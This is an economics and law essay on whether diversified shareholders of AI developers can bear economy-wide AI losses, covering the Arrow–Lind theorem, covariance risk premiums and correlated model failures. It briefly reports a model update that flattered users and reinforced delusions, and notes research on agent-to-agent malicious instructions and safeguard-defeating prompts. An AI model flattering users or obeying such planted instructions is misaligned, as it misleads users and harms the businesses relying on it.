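# Systematic risk and the limits of diversification for economy-wide AI losses

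## The argument that large AI developers can best absorb losses

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, the cost may fall on the victim, the company that developed the system, the company's insurers and shareholders, or the taxpayer. Tort law, which governs when an injured person can recover a loss from whoever caused it, determines how much of the cost moves from the victim to the company. Lawyers and economists usually give two reasons for moving it. A company that has to pay for harm has a motive to prevent it. A large company can also often absorb a loss that would ruin the victim, because it spreads the loss across thousands or millions of shareholders who each give up only a little.

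The second reason, that large AI developers can best absorb losses, comes from the economics of risk and insurance. It works well for most accidents but is less obviously right for an economy-wide loss, meaning one large and widespread enough to lower the wealth or consumption of most people at the same time. How economists measure the cost of bearing a risk helps explain why.

### Expected loss and the risk premium

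Suppose a person has $100,000 and faces a 1% chance of losing half of it. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, here 1% of $50,000, or $500. Most people would pay more than $500 to avoid this risk because they are risk-averse. An extra dollar matters more to them when they are poor than when they are rich, so losing $50,000 hurts more than a hundred times as much as losing $500.

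Economists describe the strength of this effect with a number, relative risk aversion, which they write as γ. If γ is 4, the value of an extra dollar falls with the fourth power of wealth, and a person who has lost half of everything values a dollar 2⁴ = 16 times as much as before. With wealth in units of $100,000, the most this person would pay to escape the risk is the amount x that solves

(1 − x)⁻³ = 0.99 × 1⁻³ + 0.01 × 0.5⁻³ = 1.07,

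which comes to about 0.0223, or $2,230. Of that, $500 is the expected loss. The other $1,730 is the risk premium, what the person would pay beyond the expected loss to be rid of the risk.

If 1,000 people, each with $100,000, agree to share this one loss equally, each faces a 1% chance of losing $50. The expected losses still total $500, but the same formula gives each person a risk premium of about a twentieth of a cent, or roughly 50 cents for the whole group. The loss is as likely and as large as before, but sharing it removes almost all of the cost of bearing the risk. For small losses, the premium rises with the square of the loss, so splitting a loss among ten times as many people cuts each person's premium to about a hundredth and the total premium to about a tenth. This effect is called risk spreading, and the Arrow–Lind theorem of 1970 states it in general form.

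Insurers pool risk, which involves many possible losses instead of one. Suppose 1,000 people each have a separate 1% chance of losing $50,000 in a given year, and they agree to split any losses. On average, ten of them will suffer a loss, and each member's share will be $500, with a standard deviation of about $157. With a million members, the standard deviation drops to about $5, so each member pays nearly the same amount every year. This works only if the losses are independent. If one event would hit every member at once, pooling doesn't reduce anyone's risk, however many members there are.

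### Diversification, systematic risk and systemic risk

A diversified investor, who holds small stakes in many companies, benefits from both spreading and pooling. A factory fire, a failed drug trial or a lost lawsuit hurts one company and has little to do with how the others are doing. Such risk is idiosyncratic, meaning it is unrelated to total wealth, and diversification can remove it. A recession, however, lowers the profits of nearly all companies together. The part of a risk that moves with total wealth or consumption is systematic, and holding more assets does not remove it. The systematic part of a share's risk is usually measured by beta, which measures how strongly the share's return moves with the market as a whole.

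Systemic risk, unlike systematic risk, is the danger that one failure spreads through connected firms or systems, as when a bank that cannot repay its lenders causes them to fail too. A jump in the oil price is systematic but not systemic, because it hurts most companies directly and doesn't need to spread from one to another. Failures that spread among a few small banks are systemic but may barely change national consumption. If such failures spread far enough, they lower everyone's wealth, and systemic risk then produces systematic risk.

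### Loss spreading in tort law

The best-known judicial statement of the loss-spreading argument comes from the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles into a restaurant refrigerator when one exploded and severed nerves, blood vessels and muscles in her hand. The case history *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound* reports that workers' compensation paid her $42.60, less than her medical bills and lost wages, and that a jury then awarded her $2,900. The court upheld the award, reasoning that bottles do not ordinarily explode unless the bottler has been negligent.

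Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted a rule of strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product whether or not it was careless. He argued that an injury may overwhelm the person who suffers it, and that this is needless because the manufacturer can insure the risk and have it "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business". The rule became California law in 1963, when the court adopted it in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*.

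In Traynor's account, the loss reaches the public through insurance premiums and the price of a bottle of Coca-Cola, and shareholders play no part. Abraham and Sharkey credit liability insurance with a defining role in creating modern tort liability. Traynor was also describing losses that can be pooled. He wrote that however haphazardly the injuries strike, the risk of them is "a constant risk and a general one". A bottler that fills millions of bottles can budget for the few that explode because they do not all explode on the same day.

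In a 1961 article, Guido Calabresi observed that "risk distribution" could mean the way liability steers resources between activities, the spreading of losses across society, or a distribution of burdens that is desirable on other grounds (Geistfeld 2014, *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*). His book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) developed these distinctions into a scheme that law schools still teach. It has three kinds of cost, which Coleman (2005) summarises in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*. Primary costs are those of accidents and of avoiding them, secondary costs concern who bears the losses and how widely they are spread, and tertiary costs are those of running the system.

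Richard Posner, a judge and one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, never accepted the second category. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, argues that leaving a victim uncompensated is not in itself a social cost. The victim could have bought accident insurance, the payout only moves money between people, and the real cost is the insurer's overhead. This objection is good wherever victims can buy insurance cheaply. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, uses a formal model to reach a similar conclusion, that once injurers and victims can both insure at a fair price, the risk-bearing reasons for preferring one liability rule to another largely disappear.

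So the loss-spreading argument matters most for losses that people cannot easily insure, and for those losses the models' assumptions matter. Shavell's benchmark, the best outcome that any rule could reach, adds up society's accident losses at their expected value. A footnote justifies this by assuming that accident risks are independent and the population is large. Viscusi and Hersch (2014), in *Assessing the Insurance Role of Tort Liability After Calabresi*, name correlated risks among the limits on using tort liability as insurance.

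Contract law has its own version of the argument. When an unforeseen event makes a contract impossible to perform, a court may have to decide which side takes the loss. Posner and Rosenfield (1977), in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*, proposed giving it to the "superior risk bearer", the party that can carry the risk at the lowest cost. Businesses do not seem to have adopted the idea. Bayern (2019), in *The Impossibility of Simple Models of Impossibility in Contract Law*, reviews a study by Uri Benoliel of contracts between sophisticated firms, which were free to write such a rule themselves. Most kept the traditional legal default, and none of the minority that changed it explicitly used the superior-risk-bearer formula. This suggests that the best risk bearer is harder to identify in a particular dispute than in theory. The formula may still be right, since working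 out who can bear a risk at the lowest cost is itself expensive and the answer is often uncertain.

### Bearing a loss and preventing it

The best risk bearer, the party that can carry a loss at the lowest cost, may not be the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply (Calabresi's phrase was "cheapest cost avoider"). For example, a night watchman could prevent a warehouse fire by checking one heater but could never pay for the warehouse, while the warehouse's insurer can easily pay but isn't there to check the heater. Shavell adds that the idea of a single least-cost avoider applies only to accidents that either party could have prevented alone. Where both parties need to take some care, the law has to give both a reason to do so.

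Traynor relied on both ideas in the same paragraph, arguing that the manufacturer can insure the risk and can also anticipate hazards and guard against them in a way the public cannot. The two roles coincide for a bottling company, so it did not matter that he treated them together. In general, though, a company's ability to bear a loss cheaply is not evidence that it could have prevented the loss, or vice versa. On the conventional economic view, as Geistfeld describes it, tort rules should first induce cost-effective care and then spread whatever risk remains.

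In Shavell's model without insurance, an injurer should pay for the full harm under strict liability if it is risk-neutral, meaning that it weighs a loss at its expected value. If it is risk-averse, the best level of damages is somewhat lower, because each extra dollar of liability also imposes a risk premium. Advocates of full strict liability therefore have good reason to want AI developers to be close to risk-neutral.

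### The argument applied to AI developers

Put as a series of steps, the case for treating AI developers as the best risk bearers runs like this:

1. The developers whose systems could cause the largest losses are large companies.
2. Many investors hold shares in them.
3. Those investors are diversified, so that a stake in any one developer is a small part of each investor's wealth.
4. A loss that takes only a small part of a person's wealth costs that person little more than its expected value.
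5. So a loss placed on a developer carries almost no risk premium, while the same loss left with its victims may carry a large one.
6. Other things being equal, the law should therefore place the loss on the developer.

Much of this argument is standard economics. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of insurance for frontier AI, treats firms as typically risk-neutral and observes that a large firm's risk is already spread over a large operation. Share prices provide some evidence too. Bednarek and Moszoro (2014), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem Revisited*, examined more than 5,000 companies listed in the United States between 1980 and 2012. A 1% rise in the concentration of institutional ownership went with a 2% to 7% fall in the ratio of a company's share price to its earnings. Investors appear to pay more for the same earnings when more owners share the risk.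 This support is indirect, since the ratio also reflects growth prospects and how easily the shares trade, and the study had to adjust for both. The regressions also control for the return implied by each company's beta, so the finding concerns the spread of ownership separately from systematic risk.

Premise 2 fits some developers better than others. Alphabet and Meta have millions of direct and indirect owners. Ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic is far more concentrated, because they have raised much of their money from venture funds and a few corporate backers. But a good deal of venture money comes from pension funds and university endowments, which are diversified, so the premise is a fair approximation for these two companies as well.

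Limited liability caps what these shareholders can lose. If a court orders a company to pay more than it owns, the company goes bankrupt and its shares become worthless, but its creditors cannot take the shareholders' houses or savings. A company with $100 billion in assets and no insurance that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it, and the victims bear the other $900 billion unless someone else covers it. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court would award, so the prospect of paying them does not fully deter it.

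### Two kinds of AI loss

Most claims against AI companies so far have fallen well below that ceiling. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) describes several. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. A Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, the largest copyright settlement in history.

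The six steps work about as well for losses like these as they did for the exploding bottle. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion pays $1.5 billion in damages, or 0.3% of its value. An investor with 1% of a $100,000 portfolio in that developer loses $3. The lawsuit doesn't affect the investor's job or the other $99,000. Even if insurers decline to cover the developer, its shareholders can bear the loss at very nearly its expected value, whereas a bereaved family or a writer without savings could not.

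Now suppose that banks, hospitals, freight companies and electricity suppliers all rely on the same developer's model in their daily work, and a faulty update makes it fail everywhere in the same week. Payments stop, deliveries go to the wrong places, and factories and shops close for lack of power or stock. The harm comes to a trillion dollars or more. The developer still has many shareholders, each with only a small stake. But they also own shares in the banks and freight companies, they work for the businesses that have closed, and many of them are among the victims, so the loss may cost each of them much more than its expected value.

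## The Arrow–Lind theorem and the condition it depends on

The case for placing losses on AI developers relies on the claim that an uncertain loss costs a person little more than its expected value if it takes only a small part of that person's wealth. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved the best-known version of this claim in their 1970 paper *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, which dealt with public projects such as dams and roads. The value of these projects is uncertain, and economists disagreed about whether a government should mark it down for that risk, as a private investor would. Jack Hirshleifer thought it should, while Paul Samuelson and William Vickrey thought a government could ignore the risk because it owns so many projects that their unexpected gains and losses nearly cancel out.

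Arrow and Lind also concluded that the government could ignore the risk, but for a different reason. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes their explanation that the result holds "not because the government is able to pool investments" but because the government divides the risk of any one investment among a large number of people. Because the theorem relies on risk spreading, it applies even to a government with a single dam. This makes it useful for thinking about AI, where the largest losses may be one-off events that no insurer could average against thousands of similar ones.

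Spreading and pooling both require independence, but of different kinds. Spreading requires the loss to be independent of whatever else the people who share it own and earn.

### The theorem and its proof

Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, list the main conditions that Arrow and Lind stated:

- The government receives all the benefits of the project, pays all its costs, and passes the difference on to taxpayers by changing their taxes.
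- The project's net return is statistically independent of the disposable income that each person would have without it.
- Each person's share of the net return shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows.

Under these conditions, the total risk premium approaches zero as the population grows, and the project is worth its expected net return. A loss is a negative return, so if enough people share a loss that meets the conditions, the total cost of bearing it is almost exactly the expected loss.

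Arrow and Lind gave a formal proof only for taxpayers with the same preferences, the same tax rates and incomes drawn from the same distribution. They added that the basic result holds without this assumption as long as everyone's share becomes small enough. Foldes and Rees gave a shorter proof that allows people to differ. Let *x* be a person's income without the project and *r* the amount the project adds to it after all taxes, which is negative for a loss. Both are uncertain. The function u(*x*) measures how well off the person is with income *x*, and u′(*x*) is marginal utility, the value to that person of one more dollar. E denotes expected value.

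1. The person gains from the project if E[u(x + r) − u(x)] is positive.
2. The change in utility equals the change in income multiplied by the value of a dollar somewhere between the old income and the new one. This is the mean value theorem from calculus. The condition becomes E[r × u′(x + θr)] > 0, where θ is some number between 0 and 1.
3. Multiplying by the number of people, n, does not alter the sign, so the condition is also E[nr × u′(x + θr)] > 0.
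4. Now let n grow. The person's share r shrinks to nothing, but nr settles down to some amount R. With equal shares, R is simply the total return on the project. Because r has vanished, u′(x + θr) becomes u′(x), and the condition becomes E[R × u′(x)] > 0.
5. If R and x are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, so the condition is E[R] × E[u′(x)] > 0.
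6. An extra dollar is always worth something, so E[u′(x)] is positive and drops out. The person gains if and only if E[R] > 0.

The answer no longer depends on the person's attitude to risk, because of two of the listed conditions. Small shares allow the project to be valued using the person's marginal utility at their existing income, and independence lets the expected value split into a product of two expected values. The proof also needs a technical condition that allows the limit to pass inside the expected value. This holds, for example, if the total return and marginal utility are both bounded. With relative risk aversion of 4, marginal utility grows without bound as wealth approaches zero, so the theorem also requires that sharing the loss not bring anyone close to ruin. This requirement is not very restrictive for ordinary losses.

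### Why the total premium vanishes

Splitting a loss among more people does not change the total expected loss, but it reduces the total risk premium, because each person's premium depends on the square of their share.

For a small risk, a person with wealth W has a premium of about half of γ/W multiplied by the variance of the loss. If a loss of size L occurs with probability p and n people share it equally, the variance for each person is p(1 − p)(L/n)². Adding up n such premiums gives

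total premium ≈ γ × p(1 − p) × L² / (2nW),

which falls in proportion to the number of people.

Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of having to pay $10 billion, and its shareholders have $100,000 each and a γ of 4. The expected loss is $100 million. With one million holders, each stands to lose $10,000 and has a premium of about $20, so the total premium is about $20 million. (The full utility calculation gives $24 million, because a tenth of a person's wealth isn't a small loss.) With 100 million holders, each stands to lose $100 and has a premium of a fifth of a cent. The total is then $0.2 million, so the holders are practically risk-neutral about this loss.

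Arrow and Lind extended the point from taxpayers to stockholders. If a stockholder's share in a firm is "a small component of his income", they wrote on page 376, the cost of bearing its risk will be very small, so managers who served the stockholders would choose the investments with the highest expected returns and largely ignore the risks. Bednarek and Moszoro tested this remark in a study of share prices and found that investors paid higher prices for the earnings of companies with more dispersed owners. These companies also expanded their fixed assets faster and held less of their balance sheet in cash, as one would expect if their managers worried less about risk.

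The remark applies less neatly to companies than to governments in one respect, because founders and employees often hold much of their wealth in one company's shares, and the risk they bear carries a premium even if it is unrelated to the economy. Unlike a national tax system, though, a stock market can spread a loss among investors in many countries.

### When other wealth falls with the loss

The stockholder remark, taken alone, mentions only the size of the stake. To see what independence adds, go back to the point in the proof where the expected value splits in two. Without independence, the split leaves something over:

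E[R × u′(x)] = E[R] × E[u′(x)] + cov(R, u′(x)).

The last term is the covariance between the project's return and the value of a dollar. It is positive if the project tends to pay when people need money most, and negative if it tends to pay when they need it least. Dividing the whole expression by E[u′(x)] converts it from utility into dollars, so the project is worth E[R] + cov(R, u′(x))/E[u′(x)].

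Magill (1984), in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, proved the general result along these lines. Writing y for a person's other income and z for the total return, Magill showed that as the person's share becomes small, the risk premium approaches that share multiplied by

−cov(u′(y), z) / E[u′(y)],

where u′(y)/E[u′(y)] differs only by a constant from what finance economists call the stochastic discount factor. The number of people appears nowhere in this expression. When everyone's share is small, the total premium is the average of this quantity over the population, and recruiting more people of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

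Now suppose that if the developer has to pay the $10 billion, each holder also loses $20,000 of other wealth, perhaps because the failure that led to the claims also cut wages and share prices. With 100 million holders, those other losses come to $2 trillion, and the developer's $10 billion is a small piece of a much larger disaster. The premium follows from a few steps:

1. For modest changes in wealth, the value of a dollar rises by about γ times the proportional fall in wealth. Here that is 4 × 20%, or 80%.
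2. The loss and the fall in wealth occur together with probability 0.01 and otherwise not at all. The covariance between the loss and the value of a dollar is therefore 0.01 × 0.99 × $10 billion × 0.8, taking a dollar's normal value as 1.
3. This comes to about $79 million. Dividing by the expected value of a dollar changes it very little, since the bad state is so unlikely.

The $79 million comes on top of the premium that the holders would have had anyway.

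| Holders | Each holder's share of the loss | Total premium if other wealth is unaffected | Total premium if other wealth also falls by $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10,000 | $19.8 million | $99.0 million |
| 10 million | $1,000 | $2.0 million | $81.2 million |
| 100 million | $100 | $0.2 million | $79.4 million |
| 1 billion | $10 | $0.02 million | $79.2 million |

Spreading the loss over more holders does not reduce the total extra premium of $79 million. Each holder's part of it is proportional to their share of the loss, not to the square of that share. With ten times as many holders, each bears a tenth as much of the extra premium, and the total stays the same.

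The approximation in the table also understates the problem. With γ at 4, a person who has lost a fifth of everything values a dollar at 0.8⁻⁴, or 2.44 times its normal value. That is a rise of 144%, compared with 80% under the approximation, and it raises the covariance premium to about $141 million. The holders would therefore pay about $241 million to avoid a loss with an expected value of $100 million. Each of them stands to lose only $100 from it, but they mind that $100 more than usual because it would come on top of the $20,000.

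The extra premium, as a fraction of the expected loss, is roughly γ times the proportional fall in other wealth. A 1% fall adds about 4% to the cost of bearing the loss, which most courts and companies could reasonably ignore. A 5% fall adds about 20%. So the theorem can be a good guide even when the independence condition doesn't hold exactly. Many ordinary claims against AI companies will be slightly correlated with the state of the economy and still cost shareholders little more than their expected value. The theorem becomes badly misleading only when other wealth falls a long way, as it would in an economy-wide loss.

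Spreading the loss still helps in that case. In the table, going from one million holders to 100 million saves about $20 million. But spreading cannot bring the total below $79 million, and neither can moving the loss to a different large group whose wealth has fallen just as far.

### Losses that come in good times

The covariance can also benefit the holders. Magill distinguished projects whose returns tend to rise and fall with people's incomes (positive dependence) from those whose returns tend to move the other way (negative dependence). Positive dependence makes the premium positive, so the project is worth less than its expected return. The premium is negative when dependence is negative, and the project is then worth more than its expected return because it partly insures people against their existing risks.

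Magill then built a model in which a common factor, such as the business cycle, drives both the project's return and people's incomes. Each also has random variation of its own. Once the project's risk is spread across enough people, its own random variation carries no risk premium. The premium is then proportional to how strongly the project responds to the common factor, so a project that swings twice as much with the business cycle has twice the premium.

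The signs reverse for a loss, which costs more than its expected value if it tends to occur in bad times and less if it tends to occur in good times. Suppose that each holder in the example is $20,000 richer than usual when the $10 billion bill arrives. The approximate formula then reduces the cost by $79 million. The full calculation reduces it by about $52 million, so holders would pay only $48 million to escape an expected loss of $100 million.

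Climate change may be a real example. Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, cites earlier work with Simon Dietz and Louise Kessler on a widely used economic model of the climate. In that model, damage from warming is larger in futures where the world is richer, since a larger economy emits more and has more to lose. The damage therefore tends to fall on people who are better able to bear it, which lowers the present value of preventing it.

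### Losses that grow with the economy

A very large loss can violate not only independence but also the theorem's requirement that each person's share of the loss become small. The proof makes this requirement look easier to meet than it is, because it lets the number of people grow while the size of the project stays fixed. If the loss grows in proportion to the population, each person's share does not shrink.

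Foldes and Rees describe three cases in which each person's share does not shrink as the population grows. The first is a public good, such as national defence, because each person still gets the whole benefit if the population doubles. The second is a project that has to grow with the population, such as an electricity grid. The third is a project whose effects fall on a small group, as when a dam floods one valley. Arrow and Lind avoided the third case by assuming that the government taxes away every benefit and compensates every loss, though they acknowledged that real governments do not do this.

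Each case has a counterpart among losses. Polluted air harms everyone who breathes it, and adding people does not reduce the harm to each person. A fault in software that most businesses use does roughly twice as much damage in a country with twice as many businesses. The harm from a faulty medical system may fall on a few thousand patients, who bear large shares of it unless somebody compensates them.

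A small change to the earlier example separates this problem from dependence. Suppose nothing threatens people's other wealth, but there is a 1% chance of an event that costs every person $20,000 of their $100,000. The expected loss is $200 each, and the full utility calculation gives a premium of about $116 each. The total premium is $116 million in a population of one million and $11.6 billion in a population of 100 million. In both cases it is 58% of the expected loss, and a larger population would not reduce that percentage.

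The premium therefore depends on the size of each share relative to its holder's wealth, and having many holders does not guarantee that shares are small. A $1 trillion loss divided among 100 million people costs each of them $10,000, the same amount that the $10 billion loss cost each of one million holders. If these people also have $100,000 each and the probability is again 1%, the premium is about 24% of the expected loss. This figure ignores limited liability and assumes that their other wealth carries no risk.

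Magill gives an extreme case in which people's only income is their share of a single project. Their other income is always zero, so it is independent of the project's return. Yet the risk premium does not vanish as the number of people grows, because each person's share, however small, is still their entire income.

### How taxes create dependence

The theorem requires that governments pass gains and losses on through taxes, but Foldes and Rees showed that doing so can undermine independence. Arrow and Lind's model in effect distributes gains and losses as fixed sums, whereas real governments mostly adjust tax rates or spending. Under a proportional income tax, a person's share of a public loss depends on their income that year. So a loss unrelated to anyone's gross income can still be related to each person's disposable income.

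In Foldes and Rees's algebra, the person's share of national income enters both the person's income without the project and the person's share of the project's return, so the two move together except in special circumstances. The only exception they thought economically interesting is a project whose benefits the government neither taxes nor keeps to fund its own spending. Many real projects do not fit this description. Farmers pay tax on the extra income they earn from an irrigation scheme, and the British government of the time treated the returns of its nationalised industries as a source of public finance.

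Even for a project that passes, independence has to hold separately for each person and for several quantities, including the person's income relative to the national average, their benefit from public spending, and the gap between private income and public spending per head. Foldes and Rees concluded that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances. That may be too harsh in practice, since a slight dependence adds only a slight risk premium.

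Dependence of this kind can also reduce what people would pay to avoid a risk. Suppose half of a population of 100 million will earn $60,000 this year and the other half $140,000, and nobody knows in advance which half they will be in. There is a 1% chance that the government will have to share a $10 billion loss among them. A flat charge would cost everyone $100, while a proportional tax would cost the lower earners $60 and the higher earners $140. If γ is 4, people would pay $100 million in total to avoid the risk of the flat charge but only about $63 million to avoid the risk of the proportional tax, because the tax falls more heavily on those who will miss the money less. Foldes and Rees note in passing that the fiscal system may help people in this way. If the government instead covered the loss by cutting services that poorer people rely on, people would pay more than $100 million to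 avoid the risk.

Taxes can also shift part of a loss from shareholders to the public, even when a court has ordered the company to pay all of it. If the company can deduct the damages from profit taxed at 21%, a $10 billion award reduces government revenue by $2.1 billion.

### What ignoring the condition costs

This does not expose a mistake in the original theorem, because Arrow and Lind wrote on page 373 that their results depend on returns being "independent of other components of national income". People later made the mistake of applying the conclusion to projects that do not meet this condition. By 1977, Foldes and Rees had pointed out that independence is unrealistic for infrastructure and basic industries, whose returns follow national income closely.

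The misuse had practical effects through the discount rate, the annual percentage by which a government marks down future benefits to compare them with present costs. Private investors demand a higher rate for projects that do well only when the economy does well, but many people read the theorem as permission for governments to use a risk-free rate for every project. In a 2014 article on the theorem's relevance and limits, Baumstark and Gollier called this a "fallacious interpretation" and argued that it had helped to expand the public sector in several Western countries.

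Gollier later estimated what the error costs, using a model of an economy with a wide range of possible investments that differ in expected return and in sensitivity to the economy as a whole. Diversification removes all the idiosyncratic risk, so only this sensitivity determines how much risk a project adds. In the model, which Gollier's working paper (2024) describes in detail, people have a relative risk aversion of 3 and can afford to fund about half of the available projects. Each year there is a 1.7% chance of a catastrophe that cuts consumption by about a fifth on average. With these settings, the model produces a risk-free interest rate of 0.86% and a premium of 2.22% for a project of average sensitivity, both close to the historical figures. The spread of sensitivities among funded projects is also close to what Gollier measured across 49 American industries.

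In this economy, people do best when they require a 0.86% return from a safe project and a higher return the more a project depends on good times. Gollier then assumes that everyone uses a single rate for all projects, equal to the average cost of capital. They fund too many projects that pay off in booms and too few that pay off regardless, which does as much harm as a permanent 15% cut in consumption. A lone investor who follows a similar rule while everyone else behaves sensibly loses 27%.

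In the scenario closest to the misreading of Arrow and Lind, everyone uses the risk-free rate. Far more projects then pass the test than the economy can pay for, so Gollier rations funds at random. If 60% of the projects that pass get funding, the harm is equivalent to a permanent 45% cut in consumption. If 80% do, it is equivalent to a 27% cut, according to the working paper. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the rationing rule, and a government that chose projects with any skill would lose less than one that chose at random.

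One of the reported checks on the model also has a problem. The working paper gives the standard deviation of consumption growth as 2.76% overall but 3.12% in ordinary years, and occasional catastrophes cannot make growth that much steadier. The stated parameters imply an overall figure of about 5%, well above the 2.9% that Gollier meant to match, so the people in the model face more risk than the historical data suggest. The direction of the result is sound, but the percentages are best read as a sign that the error can be expensive.

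Most governments still use a single discount rate. According to Gollier, France is the only country that requires a rate sensitive to each project's risk. Norway used a similar system from 1997 to 2012, then dropped it after an official report argued that it gave interested parties too much room to choose convenient assumptions. The Netherlands has a simplified version with three rates. Elsewhere, governments give no extra credit to projects that pay off in a crisis, such as stronger building codes in earthquake zones or spare capacity for treating patients in a pandemic. A measure that prevents an economy-wide AI loss also pays off in a crisis, so it is worth more than the expected loss it avoids.

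Some economists doubt that the error is so costly. Spackman (2021) describes a forty-year divide over the question in work on social discounting. The costs and benefits of public spending are often correlated with income, but the cost of this systematic risk is trivial under the conventional analysis that many governments use. Investors demand much higher returns on shares than that analysis predicts, and economists disagree about whether those market premiums should apply to public projects.

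Much of the disagreement comes from whether the model includes rare catastrophes. In the textbook model, which leaves them out, the annual premium for systematic risk is roughly γ times the variance of consumption growth. With a γ of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.9%, that is 3 × 0.029², or about 0.25% a year, which is small enough to ignore for most roads and bridges. Gollier's premium is almost nine times as large because his model includes them, and the value of a dollar rises steeply in a catastrophe. An economy-wide AI loss would be such a catastrophe, so a premium calculated from ordinary recessions would greatly understate the cost of bearing it.

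## How an AI failure could reach every portfolio at once

The covariance premium becomes large only if an AI failure gives its victims a claim against the developer and makes a great many people poorer at the same time. This might happen through a defect in a model that many businesses use, an attack on or outage in infrastructure they share, a physical or biological catastrophe, or a fall in the value of AI companies' shares and debt.

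The size of the loss matters as well as its timing. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so a $300 billion loss is 1% of annual output. If everyone shares that loss equally, it adds only about 4% to the cost of bearing a claim that arrives at that moment. Thousands of companies can therefore suffer the same failure on the same day without much effect on their owners. The premium matters only if the loss is several times larger or falls much more heavily on the developer's own shareholders.

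### A defect in a model that many firms use

Businesses that use AI mostly rent it. A bank that wants an automated customer service agent can pay Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for access to a model instead of building one. Those three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report on how to insure AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight.

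When a provider changes a model, the change reaches its customers at about the same time. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found that it reinforced people's delusions. A similar fault in how a model reads invoices or drug doses could cause errors in thousands of businesses before anyone noticed. Human employees make mistakes too, but no single change affects how all of them work at once.

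When many firms rely on the same few AI providers, their combined losses can vary far more from year to year, even if the expected total stays the same. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI error. The expected total is $1 billion. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of that total is only about $0.1 billion, so losses change little from year to year. Suppose instead that 80% of the firms are divided equally among three providers, each with an independent 1% chance a year of a defect that hits all its customers. The expected total is still $1 billion, but the standard deviation rises to about $4.6 billion. In about 97 years out of 100, the firms lose around $0.2 billion in total, and in the other three they lose about $27 billion or more.

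An insurer that had covered all these firms might not survive the bad year. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, a single model failure could trigger thousands of correlated losses among unrelated policyholders, which makes the risk more like terrorism or a pandemic than ordinary accidents. But $27 billion is less than 0.1% of US output. The firms' losses are strongly correlated with one another but only weakly correlated with their shareholders' total wealth. To cause an economy-wide loss, a defect would have to disrupt something as basic as payments or go unnoticed for a long time.

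Some features of the AI industry make such a widespread failure less likely. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues report that most companies building AI applications keep a backup ready from another provider. The technology also changes so fast that a hidden flaw may disappear before it does much harm, whereas people can breathe in a toxic chemical for decades. A backup helps most when a model stops working altogether, and less when the model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because the customer then has no reason to switch. If all customers do switch at once, the remaining providers may not cope with the extra demand. Model providers also do not yet have the big cloud companies' record of reliability.

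Some flaws could also affect all the providers at once. Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another, prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models, and weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to other software. Agents might also cause harm by reacting to one another, as trading algorithms have done in sudden market crashes. If no single agent is faulty, the victims may struggle to find a developer to sue. So far, none of the demonstrated attacks that could disable agents everywhere has led to a major loss, and the odd behaviour researchers have seen in groups of agents has been short-lived.

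The 80% figure is also limited because it measures market share, not how firms use the models. A firm that uses a model to draft emails would suffer much less from a defect than one that uses it to approve payments. Trout and colleagues themselves say that nobody systematically tracks the percentage of deployed agents that rely on the same three providers.

### An attack or outage in shared infrastructure

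Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. Google is also a leading model provider. A business with a backup model from a second company may still depend on the same data centres for both models. Cloud outages also hit firms that don't use AI.

An ordinary cloud outage gives nobody a claim against an AI developer, but an outage caused by an AI system is an AI loss. An agent might damage something it has access to, or a model might help an attacker. An attack can do more harm than a fault of the same kind because the attacker can pick the targets whose combined failure would hurt most and hit them all on the same day.

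AI has already made it easier to find openings for such attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company at first restricted access so that defenders could repair their systems. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, shipped 423 security fixes that month with the model's help, compared with 258 in all of 2025. The ability to find flaws can make a correlated loss less likely if defenders use it first, and more likely if attackers do.

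### What shared failures have cost so far

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost service on the same morning because they all ran the same program and received the same update. A defect in a shared AI model would spread the same way.

Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars for the United States as a whole. Even $50 billion would be less than 0.2% of a year's US output. By the approximation above, a claim arising that day would have been less than 1% more costly for a developer's shareholders to bear than the same claim on any other day.

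The outage was short, which kept the total down. The United States produces about $82 billion of goods and services a day. A failure that stopped a tenth of the economy would have to last more than a month to cost 1% of a year's output, even if firms never made up the lost work. So an outage is unlikely to cause an economy-wide loss unless it destroys equipment or data, lasts for weeks, or frightens people into spending and investing less.

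### A physical or biological catastrophe

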